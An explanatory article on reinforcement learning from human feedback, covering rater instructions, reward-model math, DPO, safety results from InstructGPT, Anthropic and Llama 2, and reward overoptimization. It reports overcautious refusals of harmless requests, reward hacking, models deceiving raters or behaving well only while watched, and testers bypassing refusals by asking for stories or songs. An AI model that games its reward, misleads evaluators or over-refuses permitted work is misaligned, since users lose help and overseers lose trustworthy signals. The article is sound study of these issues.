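# Human feedback from large numbers of raters as a way to make language models safer

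## What do raters do, and how do their ratings change a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. A developer pays people to compare outputs, fits a second model to predict which ones they would prefer, and then trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when researchers trained software agents to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. It reached a wide public in 2022 with ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained using RLHF. The method's earliest uses included making chat models more useful and less harmful.

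Developers need human feedback because a language model after pretraining (training to predict the next word of web text) continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, before any further training. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Nobody has a formula for "helpful and harmless" that could correct this, but people can often recognise the better of two answers, and RLHF turns their judgements into a training signal.

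### One rating, from prompt to choice

A rater is a person paid or asked to judge particular model outputs. Crowd raters need no specialist training, while expert raters are chosen by developers for their knowledge of a field. The classic description of raters' work is the unusually detailed account of OpenAI's InstructGPT project in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that checked, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive and which output was better.

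Suppose a user asks how many painkillers to take for a bad toothache. Output A gives the limit printed on the packet and suggests a dentist. Output B, which is longer and friendlier, says to keep taking tablets until the pain stops. The rater sees the prompt, both outputs and a page of written instructions. Raters for InstructGPT were instructed to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless one. They could prefer the other only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside any high-stakes domain. Medical advice was listed as high-stakes, so a rater following these instructions should clearly prefer A.

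Those instructions were for the final evaluation. While collecting the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, because deciding when a model should refuse raised design questions that they left for later. If the more dangerous of two answers was also the more useful, the same rater could have chosen it for the training data and rejected it in the final evaluation. The people who write the instructions therefore have a large say in what counts as "safer".

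InstructGPT raters scored each output from 1 to 7, answered yes/no questions about it, and then ranked the four to nine outputs for each prompt. A comparison is a judgement that one output is better or safer than another for the same prompt, so a ranking of four outputs contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a simpler interface in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Raters chatted with a model, saw two outputs at each turn, and chose which one the conversation would continue from. Both methods produce preference data, a collection of comparisons used in training.

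Raters do not always agree. Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how far beyond chance, different raters give the same judgement on the same output. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd raters only about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so even 73% is a little under halfway between chance and full agreement.

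### From choices to scores

The reward model is a model trained on preference data to predict which outputs raters would prefer. It usually starts as a copy of a language model with the last layer replaced, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an output where it would otherwise return a next word. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. If the reward model gives output A the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

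$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. The higher-scoring output's chance rises to about 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the gap matters. This is a problem for safety because no particular score marks an output as acceptable. If both outputs are dangerous, the less dangerous one still wins the comparison and gets the higher score.

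Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives more probability to the choices raters actually made. For each comparison the quantity to reduce is

$$-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the untrained reward model favors friendly answers and scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5. It gives A a 27% chance of winning, and the loss on this comparison is 1.31. If training moves the scores until A leads by 1, the loss falls to 0.31. Each training step pushes on the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gives the answer the rater rejected, which falls from 0.73 to 0.27 here. The model therefore changes most on comparisons where it gave the rater's choice a low probability, whether its scores were flawed or the rater made a mistake, and hardly changes on those it already predicts with confidence.

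Training on a whole dataset adjusts the gaps between scores to match how raters voted. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is about 1. The gap would be the same whether every rater was hesitant or a quarter of them firmly preferred B, because the formula has no separate term for disagreement. The scores can still predict votes quite well. The Anthropic team compared predicted probabilities with real choices and found that a reward model trained on helpfulness alone was very well calibrated, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. InstructGPT's reward models picked the preferred output about 72% of the time for raters whose choices were in the training data, which is roughly how often those raters agreed with one another.

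### From scores to a changed model

No rater takes part in the last stage. The language model receives a prompt and writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In Lambert's account the standard objective has two parts, which in slightly simplified notation are:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

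Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an output that $\pi$ writes, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. Training aims to maximize the average score minus a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures this drift by taking the logarithm of how many times likelier $\pi$ is than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to write a given output, averaged over the outputs of $\pi$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized.

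Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 and had the model make 256,000 attempts at about 31,000 prompts without human labels. If the new model is about 150 times as likely as the old one to write some output, the penalty for that output is only 0.02 times the logarithm of 150, or about 0.1. So at the exact optimum of the objective, a score advantage of 0.1 is enough to multiply one output's odds over another by about 150. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that advantage means raters would prefer the output just 52.5% of the time. Real training runs may stop far from the optimum, but a small, consistent preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

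The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only on outputs somewhat like those raters have seen. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models trained without the penalty often learn to write nonsense that scores well. This is an extreme case of overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

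Developers can also skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO, introduced the best-known way of doing so. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Turn that equation round and the score becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier an output has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two outputs to the same prompt meet. Put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer can train the language model on the comparisons directly:

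$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, $y_c$ the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one. The penalty for drift has not gone away. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, it survives inside the comparison with the starting model. DPO is much simpler to run, and its inventors reported results as good as or better than the older algorithms. Later assessments are cooler. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, report that such implicit scores generally predict preferences less well than an explicit reward model, and Lambert finds that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out". The rater's task is identical in both.

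RLHF also makes up a smaller share of training than it did in 2022. Developers now run many rounds of training after pretraining, and the fastest-growing part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. This probably has a limited effect on safety work, because there is no comparable check for whether advice to a distressed person was harmful. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model trained mainly with verifiable rewards, still went through a final stage that included reward models of general preferences.

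### Other forms of feedback

Comparisons are popular because they are quick and easy, but they don't record how much better one answer is than the other. In an example from Casper and colleagues, actions of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise sees a value of 0. The evaluator therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, although the value they see in B averages 4. Likewise, a slightly rude answer and one that could have killed someone both enter the data as "lost". Anthropic asked raters how strong their preferences were, but used this only to discard comparisons with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally.

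Numerical scores show how much better one output is than another, which a simple comparison does not. They take more effort, though, and vary more between raters, since one person may give a 5 where another gives a 6. Safe/unsafe labels are quicker and, unlike comparisons, show whether an output is acceptable at all, provided that raters can apply the category. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped this question because raters had to speculate about how somebody would eventually use the text. They substituted narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. A rubric extends this approach by giving raters a written list of criteria for scoring an output. One example in *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) is a dialogue system whose developers wrote a set of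 rules and asked raters whether an output broke them.

In a written correction, the rater edits the output or explains what is wrong with it. This provides far more information per judgement, and a developer can turn an edit into a comparison by treating the corrected version as the preferred one. But written corrections are slow to produce and depend heavily on the rater's skill.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a product's users cost almost nothing to collect. Users also know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt, while paid raters have to guess. But users follow no instructions, choose when to click, and usually see only one output, with no other to compare it to. Some may click in bad faith, and Casper and colleagues warn that data taken freely from users can be biased or even poisoned.

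### Why safety and helpfulness often get separate judgements

A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. If a rater gives one overall verdict, the rater has already traded helpfulness against harmlessness, and the developer can't recover how. If raters judge the two separately, the developer can decide later how much each should count, and can change that balance without paying for new ratings.

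Another reason is that ordinary prompts seldom raise safety questions. Only 6.9% of the annotated prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training set involved sensitive content, and most of the specific harms on the yes/no list occurred too rarely to show a statistically significant difference between models. A developer who wants many judgements about safety therefore has to seek out conversations that raise safety questions. The Anthropic team asked raters to seek help in one set of conversations and to provoke the model into harmful outputs in another, which produced about 118,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness. In the second set, raters picked the more harmful output at each turn, so the conversations grew more harmful as they went on. The team came to believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have raters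 pick the better output instead.

### What "more feedback" can mean

Rating is appealing to scale because the work is easy to divide. One rating takes minutes and comes with written instructions. Raters don't need to know machine learning or wait for each other to finish, so it seems a developer with more money can hire more people. The early projects were smaller than this allows. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, and Anthropic at first got about 80% of its data from roughly 20 workers.

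There are different ways to allocate 100,000 judgements, though. Having one rater judge each of 100,000 pairs of outputs covers the widest range of situations, provided the pairs really are different. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons drawn from the same ranking were so correlated that shuffling them together as if they were independent made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Using five raters per pair reduces the number of pairs to 20,000, which covers fewer situations but lets individual raters' mistakes cancel out. Anthropic leaned towards coverage, hoping that diverse data would be as good value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

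The third option is to change who does the rating. More people of the same kind will tend to notice and miss the same things. Bringing in doctors, speakers of another language, or people from a group that the outputs might insult can change the verdict. InstructGPT offers only thin evidence on this. The researchers split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups included. The drop is small, but all the raters were hired through the same two channels and passed the same screening, and about three-quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35.

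How much safer have judgements like these made models so far? How much would rating more outputs, or using more raters or more kinds of rater, add, and at what point would it stop helping?

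## How much safer have raters made language models?

Human ratings made the chat models of 2022 and 2023 safer in ordinary conversation. The models invented fewer facts and wrote less toxic text. Those that raters had also judged on dangerous help became harder to provoke into giving it. The size of the gain is harder to measure, because developers usually changed several things at once and sometimes had a reward model instead of people score the results. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but their experiments still show what raters did and what changed afterwards.

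### InstructGPT: safer for users who asked for safety

To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate, and ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had raters compare their outputs with GPT-3's.

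Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. Raters who had contributed nothing to the training data had similar preferences. But these figures measure how much people liked the answers overall, and most of the prompts had nothing to do with safety.

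Human feedback substantially reduced false statements in tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarization. InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time in these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results are less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gain in one place as a doubling of truthful and informative answers and in another as small but significant, and their smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

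The results on toxic language depended on what the user asked for. The researchers gave the models 1,729 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test of whether a model continues text in a toxic way, and had raters and an automatic classifier judge the continuations. When both models were told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when both were told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Training had made the model better at following instructions, whether users wanted respectful text or abuse.

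The least toxic model in the project learned only from the contractors' example answers, not from rankings. Raters also liked its outputs least, and the researchers suspected that it often wrote very short or broken text. The rankings improved the answers a great deal, but these results don't show that they reduced toxicity beyond what imitation had achieved. InstructGPT also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, which check whether a model assigns a higher probability to one sentence in a matched pair than to the other.

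Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their InstructGPT models was that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause real harm. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had told raters to put helpfulness first when producing the training data. InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence about what safety ratings can achieve, since its raters mostly weren't rating safety. It is better evidence that models learn whatever raters are told to reward. For example, the researchers had asked raters to value admissions of uncertainty, and they suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged so much. When they asked it what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

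### Anthropic's assistant: less harm, more evasion

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers asked crowd raters about harm directly and mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Raters made about 42,000 of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons while talking to the project's first model. They made only about 2,000 with its improved successor and none with the models used in the last five weeks, although they kept comparing those models for helpfulness. Nearly all the safety data therefore described the failures of a model the team had since replaced.

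The most informative test compared models with 52 billion parameters, one trained only on helpfulness comparisons and another on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Crowd raters found it far easier to get harmful outputs from the helpfulness-only model, and the other was still very helpful. Since the harmlessness data was the main difference between them, this is good evidence that the raters' judgements made the model safer. However, the results are relative scores from head-to-head choices, so they show which model raters found less harmful but not how often either one wrote something dangerous.

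The same data showed a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, the more detailed and practical answer is the more helpful one, so a reward model trained only on helpfulness will score it higher, even though it is also more harmful. A reward model trained only on harmlessness makes the opposite mistake on everyday requests. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this problem for the reward models, and larger ones handled the mixture better.

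The conflict reappeared when the team trained the chat model. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The Anthropic team's explanation was that harmlessness is easier to achieve than helpfulness. A model can score well on harmlessness by detecting a sensitive request and writing something like "I can't answer that," but to score well on helpfulness it has to give informed explanations. During training, the harmlessness scores rose to the extreme upper end of the range in the raters' data, while the helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary part of their range. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness.

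Collecting more of the same harmlessness data would not have fixed this. Raters had picked the more harmful output at each turn, so after the first turn of a conversation the data contained hardly any good replies to a harmful request. The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the final training. Asking raters to pick the better output instead would bring a different difficulty, because in early trials some raters got confused and made errors when they had to provoke a harmful output and then pick the least harmful one.

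An evasive answer can also do harm that these ratings miss. If someone describes a crisis and gets a stock recommendation to seek help, a rater may well judge the answer harmless, even if a more attentive one would have been much safer for that person.

Honesty improved less directly. The researchers told raters that lying isn't helpful, and larger models did better on TruthfulQA after training. But the researchers did not expect raters to check many facts, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. In one test about US presidential elections, the reward model scored a fluent explanation that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an admission of ignorance. The researchers did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

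### Llama 2: what happened when Meta added safety data

A year later, *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that Meta had collected 1,418,091 comparisons for helpfulness and safety, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had used. For the safety comparisons, raters wrote a prompt that they thought would provoke an unsafe answer, then used written guidelines to choose the safer of two outputs. The guidelines covered crime, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, law and money.

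The raters also recorded whether each output was safe. Both outputs were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. In the remaining 35%, raters preferred one unsafe output to another. The researchers excluded any case in which a rater had preferred an unsafe output to a safe one, because they believed that safer answers would also be better. They then trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness.

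To find out what the safety data contributed, Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of the model. Each used the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 samples, plus none, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or all of about 100,000 safety samples. The researchers then gave each version safety prompts and helpfulness prompts, and scored the answers with the two reward models.

As the share of safety data increased, the average safety score rose sharply and the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared. The loss of the worst answers matters more, since a model that is usually safe can still do serious damage with a few terrible answers. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which the researchers suggested was because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data.

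This average included some losses. The version with all the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts, or one in 2,000. It refused far more often on 210 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. In one example of how the behavior changed, a user says they are taking part in a comedy roast, an event where people insult each other for fun, and asks for jokes.

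| Safety data used | What the model wrote | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Crude insults and a reminder not to hurt anyone | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Crude insults and a longer reminder | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | A refusal to be offensive, then some mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | A refusal and general advice about humor | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | A refusal and general advice about humor | 0.93 | 0.38 |

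Almost all of the gain in the safety score came between 10% and 25% of the data. After that, the model became less useful to the person asking and barely safer, even by the safety score. This is a single prompt, so it doesn't show that a quarter of the data would have been enough in general, but it illustrates why an average over ordinary prompts is a poor way to look for overcaution, which is concentrated in requests that merely resemble harmful ones.

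There are two reasons to be careful with the main result. The first is that the safety reward model, rather than people, scored the six versions' answers. That model agreed with raters on 94.3% of test comparisons where the rater had called one output significantly better, but on only 64.5% of safety comparisons overall. It could probably detect a large improvement but not a subtle one, and if it scored refusals too highly, a version that only refused more often would appear safer. The second is that the description of the training is ambiguous. The researchers place the experiment in the RLHF stage but refer to the recipe they used for imitating example answers, so the 100,000 samples may not have been 100,000 comparisons.

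### What people found when they tested Llama 2

Meta had people judge the finished chat models on about 2,000 prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. Three raters scored each response, which counted as unsafe if a majority saw a violation of the safety guidelines. Llama 2-Chat did as well as or better than ChatGPT and several openly available models. One version of Llama 2-Chat and a rival model, Falcon, both had violation rates of around 4%, but Falcon's rate was low partly because it wrote only a sentence or two, which made it less helpful. All the models gave more unsafe responses in conversations with several turns than to single questions.

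Touvron and colleagues warn that their content standards probably favored their own models. Comparing rival products also can't show how much of Llama 2-Chat's low rate came from its raters. Comparing the largest chat model with the same model before any of this training is more useful for that. On ToxiGen, an automatic test for hateful language about different groups, the share of toxic outputs fell from 24.6% to 0.01%. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50% to 64%.

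The two results probably differ because toxic language is easy for a rater to notice and for a model to avoid, whereas a rater has to know the subject to recognize a true answer, and a model has to know it to give one. Neither figure isolates the effect of comparisons, because the chat model had also been trained to imitate several thousand safe answers written by people. The researchers also had it answer risky prompts under an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give those answers without the instruction.

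Meta also organized red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. More than 350 people took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, successful attacks on the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. This may be the project's most persuasive safety result, because the testers were trying to defeat the model. At the lower rate, a patient tester could still succeed several times in a working day.

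### Which harms the evidence covers

All three projects mostly measured harm that a rater can see in a piece of text. The evidence of improvement is strongest for toxic language and for help with openly harmful requests, once raters have judged the model on them. It is weaker for false statements. The models became more truthful on average, but raters could reward a confident error that they lacked the time or knowledge to check.

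There is little evidence that human feedback reduces social bias. InstructGPT showed no improvement, and the Anthropic team found that training made the model write more positively about all racial and religious groups, but still more positively about some than others. Evidence is also scarce for languages other than English. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and Meta's testers examined only English outputs, although some of their prompts were in other languages.

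None of these experiments tracked what happened to users. A rater can judge that a medical answer looks reckless, but the data don't record whether anyone took the advice. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a model's effect on people would require studying complete products in use.

Meta's testers checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and considered the findings marginal. That is reassuring about a model from 2023, but it is weak evidence of what ratings would do in a more capable one, because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge looks safe on such a test whether or not its training taught it to refuse. The tests were also limited to chatbots, and did not cover software agents that act over many steps or a model that behaves well only while people are checking.

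These results don't establish that more ratings would make current models proportionally safer. Developers now start from stronger models and use more kinds of training, so the share of safety that comes from human judgement could have risen or fallen. Learned preferences still played a part in DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but that doesn't show how many of the underlying judgements came from people, or how much safer those judgements made the model. To find out, a developer would need to publish the number and source of its safety judgements and compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the human judgements. Meta's six versions are still a good template for such a test, especially if people scored the answers.

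### Has RLHF reduced risk overall?

Even if ratings make each conversation safer, RLHF could have made the world less safe by speeding up AI development or making faults harder to see. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagree about whether it has.

Defenders of RLHF include the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both the 2017 work behind the modern method and the InstructGPT paper, and Buck Shlegeris. They consider it a useful baseline that leaves the hard problems open. They think ratings from unaided people are clearly not enough to control a very capable system, because the raters may not know whether an action is good, or may be confidently wrong, in which case training rewards the model for misleading them. Even perfect ratings, in their view, might not help against a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power.

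The case for the method is that most plausible ways of building safe systems will involve training a model on somebody's judgement of its behavior. If so, researchers will need to know how to do this well, and it is better to learn on weak models. AI tools can later help the people giving judgements, and red teams can look for the situations in which a model behaves worst. Improving RLHF would then be valuable as work on one component of a safety plan, but RLHF would not be a complete plan however much it improved.

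Critics answer that the early benefits went mainly to companies. They argue that the method turned awkward models into products, which attract investment and speed up development, leaving less time to solve the problems that even the defenders consider open. The projects' own results support the first part of this argument. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, and the main RLHF run for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. The Anthropic team found that large models lost almost no ability from this training, and concluded that there was little reason to deploy models without it. Companies will adopt a safety method that takes little computing and improves the product, but such a method also gives them a reason to release more models sooner.

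A model can behave better per conversation and still produce more harmful outputs in total if people use it more. If ratings cut the share of harmful outputs by three-quarters but also made a model so useful that people used it ten times as much, the total number of harmful outputs would rise to two and a half times what it was. The benefits would rise as well, and some of those people would otherwise have used a less safe model. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the three projects tried to measure the real ones.

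Defenders of RLHF accept that it may have sped up the arrival of powerful AI, and that this may be bad, but they dispute how much difference it made. One of their arguments is that RLHF gets more useful work out of a given model, so people can meet their needs with a less capable and probably less dangerous system. InstructGPT's smallest model is a good example. But this argument holds only if developers settle for the smaller model, and OpenAI also trained a 175-billion-parameter version in the same project.

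The other main criticism is that RLHF hides faults behind polite outputs. Raters can only correct the faults they notice, so training removes those and leaves the rest, and the model then looks better than it is. Politeness can also mislead the public and policymakers about how well developers understand these systems. Meta's testers saw a mild version of this problem. Some models would write that certain content was not appropriate to discuss and then provide it anyway, and testers could often get past a refusal by asking for a song or a story, which showed that the models still had the unwanted ability. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also retrain it to behave badly, probably at low cost.

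Defenders largely agree with the diagnosis, but they reply that any training based on how outputs look to an evaluator has this weakness, and that nobody has a competitive alternative that avoids it. They argue for giving evaluators better tools and searching harder for hidden failures. Meta's testers, for example, found the polite but unsafe answers and reported that the latest models no longer gave them. Critics can fairly respond that people could recognize this fault as soon as they saw it, and that they are most worried about faults that are harder to recognize.

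Defenders also doubt that safety researchers could have prevented any of this by staying away. They argue that a small amount of RLHF is enough to make a model seem well behaved, so companies would have managed that without them. This is more convincing for later work than for the first papers, which may have changed when the method became available. The commercial objection matters little if usable chatbots would have arrived within a year or so anyway. But if those papers moved the whole industry forward by several years, that is a reason to count them against the safety gains, unless the extra experience with weaker models has taught researchers something they could not have learned in the time lost.

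## How much does each further rating or rater add?

Having more raters judge the same output cancels out only the mistakes they don't share. Training the reward model on more comparisons makes it more accurate and harder to exploit, although each comparison adds less than the one before.

### More raters for the same output

Suppose several raters score how harmful an answer is, from 0 to 10, and the answer has a true score that each rater misses by some error. Assume that the errors are zero on average, that each has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two raters have correlation $r$. (In this section $r$ is a correlation, not a score from a reward model.) The variance of the average of $k$ ratings adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, one for each ordered pair of raters:

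$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{k^2}\big[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)r\big]$$

With independent errors, $r$ is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/k$. Comparing the two expressions gives the number of independent raters who would do as well as the $k$ real ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

| Raters hired | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
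|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 25 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If the correlation $r$ between raters' mistakes is 0.2, five raters count as 2.8 independent raters, a hundred count as 4.8, and no number of raters can count as more than 5. The limit is always $1/r$, because the variance of the average is $r\sigma^2 + (1-r)\sigma^2/k$, and only the second term shrinks as the number of raters $k$ grows. That term comes from mistakes peculiar to each rater, while the first comes from mistakes that raters have in common. If a typical rater is off by 2 points and $r$ is 0.2, the average of five raters is typically off by 1.2 points, the average of a hundred by 0.91, and the average of a million by 0.89.

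After the first few raters, reducing the correlation between raters' errors therefore helps more than adding people. Five raters with a correlation of 0.05 are equivalent to 4.2 independent raters, which is almost as good as 25 raters with a correlation of 0.2. Developers can't infer this correlation from inter-rater agreement, because raters who share a mistake agree just as much as raters who are all correct.

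### Majority votes

When raters choose between two outputs, the usual way to combine their choices is a majority vote. If raters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 is right 68% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an old mathematical argument for trusting crowds. But if each rater is wrong more often than right, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. With 101 raters who are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

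A developer who knows only that raters are right 60% of the time on average doesn't know which of these cases applies to a particular comparison. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of comparisons and 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those depend on a medical fact that most people get wrong. Average accuracy is still 60%, but a majority of 101 raters is right on nearly all of the easier comparisons and wrong on nearly all of the harder ones, so its overall accuracy is 75% instead of 98%. This creates a correlation of only 0.125 between raters' mistakes.

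The developer can't tell from the votes which comparisons the majority got wrong. About 70% of raters pick the better output on the easier comparisons, and about 70% pick the worse output on the harder ones, so the developer sees a 70–30 split both times. More votes would make the developer more confident in both results. Someone would have to check a sample of comparisons by a more reliable method to find the quarter where most raters pick the worse output.

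This reasoning assumes that one of the outputs really is better. Where people legitimately disagree about what is safe, extra raters instead show how opinion is split.

Developers can also cancel out individual mistakes without collecting several votes on the same comparison. A reward model uses the same parameters to score every output, so other raters' choices on similar questions can offset one rater's mistake on a question about painkillers. Collecting more comparisons therefore gives some of the benefit of adding more raters, but neither method corrects a mistake that most raters make on similar questions, because the reward model learns it. More comparisons also cover a wider range of questions and outputs, which matters a great deal once a language model starts training against the reward model.

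### How training exploits a reward model's errors

Overoptimization starts with errors in the reward model. The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so its scores partly reflect quality and partly reflect error. Training the language model to get high scores therefore favors overrated outputs as well as good ones. As training continues, the outputs also become less like the ones raters compared, and the reward model's errors grow larger. Eventually most of the remaining ways to raise the score exploit these errors, and quality falls while the score keeps rising.

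Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality with human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

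They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ outputs to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of drift from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

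$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. (This $\beta$ is a fitted number, not the weight on the drift penalty.) With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1, at about 150 candidates per prompt, and the score falls to 0.75 at 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

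Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality by itself. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of any extra score is real improvement and half is luck, so quality still rises, but by less than the score. For quality to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about unfamiliar outputs. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the comparisons, the reward model learns to score length highly, and training then makes answers far longer than is helpful. The researchers had seen very long answers of this sort in other InstructGPT experiments.

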